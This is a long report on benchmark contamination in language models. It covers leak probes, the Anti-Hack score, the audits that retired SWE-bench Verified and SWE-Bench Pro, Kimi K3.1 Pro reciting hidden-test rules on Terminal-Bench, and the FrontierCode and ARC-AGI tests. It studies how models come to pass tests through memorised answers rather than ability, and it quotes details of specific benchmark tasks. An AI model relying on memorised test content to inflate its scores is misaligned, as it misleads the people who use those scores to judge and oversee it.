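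Spiesberger and colleagues consider a more general objection, that developers could cover every common task in training and make performance on unfamiliar tasks less important. They accept this as a reasonable goal, but reply that developers should then say openly that they no longer keep training and test data strictly separate. They add that even very good coverage may be less useful than the ability to handle new kinds of problem. This seems right, since people often turn to a model because their problem is unusual.

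### Models that recite the test

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for leaked questions in four base models using few-shot continuation. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. A base model will normally make up more questions in the same format. Some models instead wrote out the benchmark's real questions, often in the original order. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced a HumanEval problem, including its misspelling of "example" as "examble".

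The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, along with any answer options and the reference answer, ignoring only differences in capitals and spacing. This is stronger evidence than Wu and colleagues got from truncated questions, because the prompt contained no part of the recited question. The table gives the percentage of questions leaked on 7 of the 20 benchmarks.

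| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| WinoGrande | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| MATH-500 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

By this strict rule, none of the models leaked any question from MATH-500, HellaSwag or PIQA. They did reproduce the wording of a few questions from each of these three tests without the matching options or answer, but never more than 5% of a test. The DeepSeek and Hy3 models leaked less than 10% of every benchmark except WinoGrande. One comparison of four base models can't show that leaks are accelerating. The evidence for a trend comes from coding agents, some of which now state requirements that appear only in hidden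 tests.

The WinoGrande figures are probably false alarms. WinoGrande's sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, such as "easier" and "harder", and have opposite answers. A model can work out one sentence from the other, which would explain why all four models have similar rates.

### Marking leaked questions wrong

Qin and colleagues also propose an Anti-Hack score, which counts every leaked question as wrong without removing it from the total. Averaged over the 20 benchmarks, this lowers DeepSeek's model from 78.0 to 76.5, Hy3 from 79.9 to 78.6, MiMo from 80.0 to 75.0 and ERNIE from 85.2 to 68.6, which moves ERNIE from first place to last. WinoGrande accounts for more than a third of the drop for DeepSeek and Hy3, although Qin and colleagues warn against treating those matches as leaks.

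This adjustment can remove far more points than the leak added. Suppose 60 of a test's 100 questions have leaked, and a model answers all 60 correctly, along with 30 of the other 40. Its score is 90, and its Anti-Hack score is 30. If the two groups are equally hard, the model would have solved 75% of the leaked questions without help, or 45, and scored 75. The adjustment therefore removes 60 points when the leak added only 15.

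In general, the adjusted score is

S = (1 − f) · u

where f is the leaked share of the test and u is the model's accuracy on the remaining questions. A model that solves every remaining question still scores only 1 − f. This is what happened to ERNIE on HumanEval, where its score fell from 100 to 3.7. The probe flagged 158 of the 164 problems, and ERNIE solved all 6 of the others.

The accuracy on the remaining questions is the adjusted score divided by 1 − f. The last column shows the range of the other three models' original scores.

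| Benchmark | ERNIE, original | ERNIE, Anti-Hack | ERNIE, questions not flagged | Other models, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100 | 76.4–98.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97 | 88.4–95.8 |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86 | 71.7–85.3 |
| GPQA | 59.2 | 32.8 | 50 | 47.5–50.9 |

The clearest sign of inflation is on GPQA, where ERNIE got about 76% of the leaked questions right but only 50% of the rest, level with the other models. By this estimate, the leak added about 9 points on GPQA and 5 on GSM8K, while the Anti-Hack adjustment removes 26 and 74.

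These estimates may overstate ERNIE's ability, because it may have memorised other questions without reproducing them during the probe. The leaked questions could also be easier or harder than the rest. Testing a less contaminated model on both groups would show any difference in difficulty, but only new questions would avoid undetected leaks.

The adjusted score also depends heavily on the matching rule. ERNIE scores 84.8 on HumanEval+, which has the same 164 problems as HumanEval but stricter tests. The two benchmarks' reference solutions often differ, so the probe flags only 6% of the problems and the adjusted score is 78.7. If matching the question alone counted as a leak, the probe would flag 99% and the adjusted score would be 1.2. The unadjusted 84.8 may overstate ability, because a memorised HumanEval solution may also pass the stricter tests.

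An Anti-Hack score is therefore best read as a conservative minimum, and even that is too high if the probe misses many leaks. Qin and colleagues are right that ERNIE's original average doesn't justify ranking it first, but the adjusted average doesn't show that it is the weakest of the four models.

### Leaks that detectors miss

Few-shot continuation suits base models, but most people use models that have been trained much further. Many detectors for these models rely on probabilities, because a model usually assigns higher probability to text it was trained on than to new text. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors on models they had deliberately trained on half the questions from six benchmarks.

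Each detector's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen leaked question above a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 50%. The best detector initially scored 89% on a contaminated version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but 80% after the model had further reinforcement learning on other questions. A simpler detector based on loss fell from 75% to 61%. The model still scored about 5 points higher on the benchmarks than one given the same kinds of training without the leaked questions, so forgetting alone does not explain the detectors' lower scores.

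Detectors did even worse when the leak came at the end of a reasoning model's training, and most were close to guessing. The models had become more confident on similar unseen questions as well as on the leaked ones, which left little difference to detect. Olmo 3's equal gains on seen and unseen murder mysteries suggest that a detector looking for memory of particular questions would have the same difficulty there.

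Detectors also perform poorly on existing models. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested current detectors on benchmarks and on models that had been through several stages of post-training, and counted only 201 of 335 detection problems as solved. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that probability-based detectors and text matching both become less reliable when the training data contains paraphrased test questions, and that a benchmark free of leaks today may enter the next collection of web text.

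### Looking for a jump after release

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* describes a check that needs only published scores. The 2025 AIME problems came out on February 6, 2025, so models released earlier can't have trained on them. If later models do better on AIME 2025 than their MATH-500 scores predict, a leak is one possible reason. The researchers fitted the equation

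logit(y) = α + β · logit(m) + γR + ε

Here y is a model's score on AIME 2025 and m is its score on MATH-500, both as fractions. R is 1 for models released after the AIME problems and 0 for earlier ones, ε is random variation, and logit means log-odds. We mainly want to estimate γ, the shift in log-odds for models released after the problems. A γ of 0.4, for example, would raise a model's predicted score from 50% to about 60%.

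Across 90 models, the estimated shift was positive but not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce a shift at least this large about 15% of the time (p = 0.15). The researchers report no clear evidence that leaks have inflated AIME 2025 scores, though they can't rule out a modest effect.

Even a clear shift could have other explanations. If later models think for longer, that might raise scores more on AIME than on the easier MATH-500. Leaked MATH-500 questions, which affected Qwen2.5, could also distort the predictions. The method can't test MATH-500 itself in this sample, because every model came out after that benchmark and there is no earlier group to compare.

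### What each method needs and where it fails

Outsiders can also look for leaks by changing the questions. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave models rewritten questions with missing details and irrelevant additions. Some models did better with these than with a faithful version, which the researchers take as a sign that scattered cues triggered recall of memorized test material. This evidence is weak because a model could receive several noisy rewrites but only one faithful version, so it may have benefited from extra computation or from details that one rewrite kept and another lost. The experiment also used only 100 multiple-choice questions, few enough for chance to move a score by several points.

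| Method | Access needed | Likely false alarms | Likely misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of the training data | The data itself | Similar passages that teach nothing useful for the test | Copies outside the searched sample |
| Few-shot continuation | A base model that can write freely | Questions built from one another, as in WinoGrande | Paraphrases and memorised questions that the model doesn't recite |
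| Probability-based detectors | The model's token probabilities | New questions that the model finds predictable | Paraphrases and leaks followed by reinforcement learning |
| A newly written twin of the test | Permission to ask the model questions | A twin that is harder than the original | Practice on the same kind of task |
| Release-date shift | Published scores for many models | Better training or longer thinking that favours the new test | Small leaks and leaks that affect both tests |
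| Noisy rewrites | Permission to ask the model questions | Gains from extra computation | Memories that the rewrites don't revive |

For closed models, outsiders usually have only the last three methods, and none of these can identify what was in the training data. Companies could search their own data for near-copies and publish the results, which would be more conclusive than any outside test. Spiesberger and colleagues also recommend reporting a related control benchmark beside each headline score, one on which the model scores well above chance. If a coding score rises by 10 points while the score on a similar test stays flat, readers have good reason to doubt that the model's coding improved that much.

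## SWE-bench Verified: a coding test that rose until it was retired

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to measure whether AI models can fix problems in real software. For the next year and a half, AI companies regularly quoted their scores on it when launching new models. In February 2026, with the best models passing about 80% of the tasks, OpenAI stopped reporting its scores and advised other companies to do the same. The models' training data had included some of the answers, and many of the tasks they still failed had faulty tests. But models had also become much better at programming over that period, so it is hard to say how much of the rise was inflation.

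### How a bug report becomes a task

Most open-source projects keep their code on the website GitHub, where anyone can read it and propose changes. Users report bugs there in posts called issues. A programmer who fixes a bug submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that usually comes with new tests. The project's maintainers review the changes and merge them into the main code if they are good enough.

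The original SWE-bench, from 2023, turns this history into tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task pairs a resolved issue from one of 12 Python projects with the pull request that fixed it. The model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own changes, called a patch. Two sets of tests then grade the patch. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second set already passes on the old code and should keep passing, which catches patches that break something else. The model never sees the tests and has to pass all of them.

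Programmers write such tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can reject another fix that works just as well. Many issues were also too vague to have a single right solution, and some tests could fail just because of the operating system or Python version. To remove tasks with these problems, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three engineers to each, and kept the 500 that became SWE-bench Verified.

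### Model, harness and repeated attempts

Epoch AI ran five models on the benchmark with a single harness, and METR later published the results for 95 of the tasks.

| Model | Release | Tasks passed, out of 95 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 30 | 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 51 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 60 | 63% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 61 | 64% |
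| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 63 | 66% |

The harness stayed the same, so the 35-point rise must come from changes in the models. Those changes include better coding, but also longer thinking and any memory of the tasks.

The best published scores were higher, rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, according to OpenAI. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, measured 63.0% for GPT-5 and 66.7% for Claude Opus 4, close to the results in the table. Developers can pick a harness that suits their model, so the harness may explain a good part of the gap between independent and record scores. Even one tester's results can be hard to compare over time. Epoch AI warns on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, and that it runs only 484 of the 500 tasks.

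Repeated attempts can also raise scores a good deal, as McFadyen and colleagues found on a successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

### The February 2026 audit

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 separate runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details of the code that a correct solution didn't need. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the task never mentioned. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

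One task comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code and includes a tool for drawing diagrams of a program's structure. A user complained that the tool ignored type hints, which programmers write to state what kind of value a variable holds. If the code declares that *a* holds text, the diagram should show that. The hidden tests begin by importing a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the complaint, so a model can fix the diagrams correctly and still fail because it gave its function a different name.

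One task is based on a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three problems in one function. The task describes only the third problem, so models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed. If the other 362 tasks are sound, 16.4% of the benchmark is faulty. A model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would then score 83.6%, so the record of 80.9% left only 2.7 points for measuring further progress.

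METR found far fewer wrongly rejected patches than OpenAI did. It asked maintainers to review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and they would have merged a patch for only one of those issues. METR's stricter question explains part of the difference. If a patch works but is too messy to merge, OpenAI would count its rejection as a fault in the test, while METR would not. One case in 27 is also statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 19%. OpenAI has not published its verdicts on individual tasks, as Ganhotra points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), so outsiders can't check them to settle the disagreement. The examples show that the faults exist, but the exact share is less certain.

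### How a faulty test rewards memory

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them involves Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task's tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that its description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought mentioned that Django had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's public release notes without seeing the benchmark. But a model that hadn't learned it, however good at programming, would have had little reason to add the parameter.

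Thirty-one of the benchmark's 500 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the record had risen in six months, though earlier models may have solved some of those tasks.

Remembering the answer helps a model much more on a faulty task than on a sound one. If a model can solve 80% of sound tasks, remembering the answer to one raises its chance of passing from 80% to nearly 100%. On a faulty task that depends on an unstated function name, remembering the answer raises the chance from nearly zero to nearly 100%, a gain about five times as large. As models improve, memory helps them less on sound tasks but just as much on faulty ones. Higher scores near the top of the scale may therefore depend more on what a model has seen than on how well it programs.

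OpenAI looked for memorised answers directly by having GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns on each task. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or their official fixes. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini, given only a task's ID, produced both Django's new rule for validating usernames and the line numbers of the change.

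GPT-5 had access to the official fix and could have revealed details of it, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such hints. The published conversations are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the answers. But OpenAI gave no counts, and the examples don't show how many points memorization added to any model's score.

### SWE-Bench Pro had similar faults

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer, and the same probing had found fewer and milder cases of memorisation. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

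OpenAI then audited this test too, in July 2026 according to Ganhotra. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

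The record score of 80.3% is higher than the share of sound tasks, which is 72.6% if 200 tasks are broken and 65.9% if 249 are. The model with that score must therefore have passed broken tasks worth at least 8 to 14 points. Some of those passes probably come from lenient tests that accept incomplete fixes. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Lucky guesses and memory could account for other passes. Because faulty tests can also reject correct fixes, removing the broken tasks could raise or lower a model's score.

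Both benchmarks have this problem because they reuse text that programmers wrote for each other. An issue can be vague when its author is available to answer questions, but a model working alone can't ask any. The maintainer who writes the tests also already knows what the fix looks like, and the model doesn't.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and rules it had never been given

Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents carry out tasks from the command line, also has hidden tests. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research used it in November 2026 to study Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had announced ten days earlier. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* summarises their report. In 23.3% of its attempts, K3.1 Pro wrote rules that existed only in the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When a task file was edited to contradict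 one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept applying the old rule. Good guessing doesn't easily explain this, because an agent that had inferred the rule from the task should have dropped it when the task changed.

Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with one attempt per task and another AI model as judge. K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and K3 on 1. They also wrote the opening of each model's reasoning to prompt it to list its instructions. With that opening, K3.1 Pro listed hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, and K3 on 6.

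Some of these matches may be educated guesses. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and K3.1 Pro listed the same ranges for all four voices that the hidden test checks. Any harmony textbook gives typical vocal ranges, but textbooks differ, so an exact match on all four is less likely by chance. Guessing is a less likely explanation in a task about radioactivity in food. K3.1 Pro found a physical reason to add a correction to its calculation but left it out because of an instruction it had never received, and its answer fell within the range that the hidden test accepts.

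K3.1 Pro also scored far higher than its predecessor, K3. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives K3 a score of 21.5% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Moonshot reported 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, and the testing company Artificial Analysis got 67% in its own run, according to 凤凰网's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The two models have the same base and differ mainly in post-training, as Maier explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The independent run shows that Moonshot reported its score accurately, but it can't rule out that the model memorized hidden rules, which would raise its score in any run.

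Nobody can yet say how much of the 44-point rise came from memory. If K3.1 Pro passed the 9 tasks in the repeat experiment only because it knew their hidden rules, memory would account for about 14 points. But it could have used such rules without mentioning them, and when prompted, it listed some for about half the tasks. Those tasks could account for the whole rise, although knowing one hidden rule is rarely enough to pass. Moonshot also gave K3.1 Pro much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, which should have made it a better agent.

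Gavin Lo and Justin Lo tried to separate memory from ability by changing familiar tasks. To build their test, MaxxBench, they altered the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, for example by demanding lowercase filenames, and updated the hidden tests to match. Many agents scored much lower on the altered tasks. When Qin and colleagues ran two models on both versions, K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

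An added requirement can also make a task harder for a model that has never seen the original, so the drops of 13 and 16 points are best read as upper estimates of how much familiarity with those tasks raised the scores. Measuring the added difficulty would require running both versions on models from before DeepSWE's release, as Haimes and colleagues did with their twin of TruthfulQA. K3.1 Pro still solved about two-thirds of the altered tasks, so it can clearly do much more than recite memorized solutions.

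### Whether a maintainer would merge the patch

A software project needs more from a patch than passing tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 patches by the five models in the table above and 47 of the original human patches. The maintainers did not know which patches were written by humans.

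The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches, although their projects had accepted all of them. Evidently, maintainers disagree with each other or change their minds. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates were still 24 percentage points below test scores on average, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the problem.

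Coding ability also rose when measured by adjusted merge rates. METR estimates that these rates climbed about 18 points a year across the five models, 9.6 points a year slower than test scores, which climbed about 28. That gap is uncertain. Without GPT-5, which wrote noticeably messier code than the Claude models, it shrinks to 4 points with a standard error of 12. Later Claude models also failed in less serious ways. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the merge rate hardly changed, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now had only style problems.

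METR does not claim that the models can't write mergeable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer usually revises a patch after review. Better prompting might also fix many of the complaints about style. On the other hand, the maintainers overlooked missing tests, which they would normally ask for.

The study can't rule out memorisation either. Its issues are old and public, and a model that remembers the original fix will write a patch that passes the tests and satisfies the maintainers. Work on new code avoids this problem, because a model can't have memorised changes that did not yet exist. Epoch AI examined 7,524 pull requests that OpenAI merged into its Codex project between April 2025 and June 2026, and asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each one without AI. A small but growing share of contributors' days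 produced work estimated at more than 24 hours. These figures are rough, because the estimates come from AI models and the project belongs to an AI company.

### FrontierCode

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark that tests whether a maintainer would merge a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote them, spending over 40 hours on each task. A patch scores zero if it misses any "blocker", a criterion it must meet before a maintainer would merge it. If it meets all the blockers, it gets a weighted score that also counts less important criteria such as readability.

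Several of the grading methods address faults found in SWE-bench. If a correct patch uses an unexpected function name, a language model adapts the tests to it, so a mismatch like `get_annotation` should no longer cause a good solution to fail. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, because a test that passes on broken code can't detect the bug. Each task's author tries to cheat the grading with a bad patch, then writes a valid solution in a different style to check that the grading accepts it.

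In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks in Cognition's benchmark. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on the equivalent part of version 1.1. The version change makes the size of the rise uncertain, but Cognition keeps the tasks private, so leaked answers are a less likely explanation than they were for SWE-bench Verified.

Version 2.0 followed on October 27, with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria test thoroughness. For example, if an issue reports a bug that also exists in neighbouring code, the model should fix both instances. The table shows six of the eight models in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026).

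| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. A patch that meets every blocking requirement can still lose marks for style, so the share of patches that meet them all must be at least 49.1% and is probably somewhat higher. The score is not necessarily the share that maintainers would merge.

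All eight models scored within 11 points of each other on version 1.1, but their scores on version 2.0 are spread over 28 points. Similarly, SWE-2 and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored a little over 90% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but on version 4 SWE-2 got 27.3% and Fable 5.1 got 55.8%. Harder tasks alone could explain the wider gaps, and so could training on tasks that resembled the old tests. The scores don't show which mattered more.

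Cognition is grading its own model, SWE-2, which fell from 50.0% on the older version to 23.9% on the newer one. Kimi K3, the model SWE-2 was built from, fell by just as much, so the drop is weak evidence that Cognition trained SWE-2 to suit the older version. Cognition's extra reinforcement learning put SWE-2 5.8 points ahead of K3 on FrontierCode 1.1, 6.2 ahead on 2.0 and 5.8 ahead on Terminal-Bench 4, which Cognition did not write. The gain held on all three tests, so it is probably real, though modest.

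FrontierCode has hidden requirements too, and they aren't always obviously fair. One task asks for a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to print every warning in a program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest in the old way. The user sees the same text, but the patch fails because the lines would go to different places if someone later changed the function. Many maintainers would object to that, though the disagreements over human patches in METR's study suggest that others would accept it.

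OpenAI called a requirement a fault when a model couldn't reasonably infer it from the task. Cognition intends FrontierCode's requirements to be inferable from the request and the surrounding code, and much of the benchmark's purpose is to test whether models can infer them. If requirements that only some models can infer leaked, other models could still meet them from memory. Cognition reduces that risk by keeping the tasks private and rewriting the solutions. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the one the project merged, so remembering the public fix is less useful.

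Outsiders have little way to check any of this. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-Bench Pro, but that comparison comes from the benchmark's maker. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

### Audit trails and what they cost

Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard be published with an audit trail. It would record how people reviewed the tasks, which they removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, and what the makers did to prevent leaks. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would also show a separate score for them.

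The second score could change a ranking. Suppose two models each solve 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so both score 80%. The first model's passes include 31 of the 82 faulty tasks, and the second's include none. On the remaining 418 tasks, the first model solves 369, or 88%, and the second solves 400, or 96%.

Thorough reviews are expensive. OpenAI's original check took about 5,100 reviews (three engineers for each of 1,699 tasks) and still missed at least 82 faulty tasks. The audit of SWE-Bench Pro took 1,430 reviews for the flagged tasks alone. At 40 hours a task, the first version of FrontierCode took at least 6,000 hours of maintainers' time, or about three years of full-time work for one person. A company can afford that more easily than a university group can. AI agents are making audits cheaper, but they found fewer broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro than the engineers did.

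Publishing a list of hidden requirements also risks putting it in the next model's training data. For function names and similar details, the simplest remedy is to state them in the task itself, so that knowing them beforehand gives no advantage. One Terminal-Bench 4.0 task, for example, tells the agent that its program must run at least 5,000 times faster than an existing one. But a benchmark can't state every requirement if it is meant to test whether a model notices what the user forgot to mention. For the requirements left unstated, an outside auditor could inspect the private tasks and publish the error rate without the answers.

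Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal tests, which now appear in launch announcements beside the public ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but gave no scores for other companies' models and didn't explain how it chose or checked the tasks. Such a test may be free of leaks, and the gain may well be real, but the score is of little use to a customer choosing between GPT-5.5 and a competitor.

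## ARC-AGI: puzzles built to resist memorisation

SWE-bench Verified took its tasks from public code, so models could see some of the answers during training. The three ARC-AGI tests use specially written puzzles, and their makers have never published many of them. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the second test and 100% on the third. The model is unlikely to have memorised the answers, but practice on similar puzzles could have helped, and its score on the third test dropped to 70.3% with a different harness.

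### Coloured grids and unexplained games

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids and then one grid without a partner. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then use it to draw the missing grid. In one public puzzle, the first grids contain green lines on a black background, and some of the lines form closed loops. The rule is to colour the space inside each loop yellow and leave the open shapes unchanged.

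The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the test in 2019 to measure how well a system learns new skills. A developer can produce a strong chess program by giving it enough practice, so its skill at chess is little evidence of how quickly it could learn something else. Chollet therefore gives each puzzle its own rule and only a few examples of it. The puzzles rely on ideas nearly everyone has, such as counting and enclosure, so knowing rare facts doesn't help. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the third version, similarly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

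The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with short turn-based games and doesn't tell the player the rules or the goal. One of them, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, played tu93 when it could write and run code. Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another to predict the patrols. A fourth program compared the predictions with what happened on the screen.

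The full version of ARC-AGI-3 gives a low score to a player who finishes a game by trying everything. For each level, it divides the number of actions a human took by the number the player took, then squares the result. A model that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1% for that level, so a model can score near zero even if it completes some levels slowly. In a 2025 preview, the number of actions only broke ties, and the limits allowed up to 96,000 steps per game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025).

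When ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests, says humans can solve all of the games, it is describing people as a group. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. Similarly, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 2 to 10 people tried each puzzle in the second version and at least two of them solved it.

### Who can see the tasks

ARC Prize divides the tasks into three sets.

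| Set | Who can see the tasks | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research and practice |
| Semi-Private | ARC Prize, and AI companies' servers during a test | Scores for commercial models |
| Private | A small number of trusted parties | Final ranking in the yearly competition |

Commercial models run on their owners' servers, so ARC Prize has to send the Semi-Private tasks there. The companies agree not to keep them, but ARC Prize accepts that some could leak over time. Competition entrants hand over their whole system, which runs without internet access, so the Private tasks are much less likely to leak.

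ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on the Public and Semi-Private sets. Developers can train on the public tasks, so a shrinking gap between the two scores may mean that the hidden tasks have leaked as well. This check stops working when a model scores almost 100% on both sets, because there is no gap left. It also isn't very sensitive on the third version, where the public games are harder than the hidden ones, so ARC Prize accepts a difference of up to 15 points when it verifies an outside team's system.

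### From 3% to 95.8% on the second version

GPT-3 scored 0% on the first version of ARC-AGI in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. That December, a preview of o3 scored 75.7% on 100 Semi-Private tasks, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). It scored 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, a gain of only about 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI had trained the preview on the public training puzzles.

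The second version keeps the coloured grids but combines rules in more complicated ways. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 scored 3% on it. That doesn't prove the earlier score was inflated, because the o3 that OpenAI released was a different version from the one it previewed, and the designers had deliberately made the new puzzles harder for AI.

According to ARC Prize (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 had the best verified score of any commercial model by December 2025, 37.6% at $2.20 per task. The winner of that year's competition scored 24% on the Private set at $0.20 per task. Eleven months later, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8%. In the 2026 competition, four teams passed 85%, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

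Chen's result is even better evidence of a real gain than Astra's, although the score is lower. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the competition's compute budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. The winning score rose from 24% to 91% in a year while the cost per task at most roughly doubled, so more inference compute can explain only a small part of the rise. The entrants also never saw the tasks.

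But cost per task doesn't include training. ARC Prize calculates it from the retail price of the tokens a model uses, and doesn't limit how much developers spend on pretraining. A team that paid for millions of practice puzzles could report the same cost per task as one that paid for none.

### Why one model scored 70.3% and 100%

The harness makes a large difference on the third version because a game can take hundreds of actions, and a player has to remember what it has learned. ARC Prize's standard harness is deliberately simple and is the same for every company's models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two ways this harness made GPT-5.6 Sol lose information. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages when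 the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next. When the conversation gets too long, it replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step known as compaction. With these two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and used about a sixth as many output tokens.

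ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses in September 2026, using the Semi-Private games. The table gives the score and the total cost of the run at four of the six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
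| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

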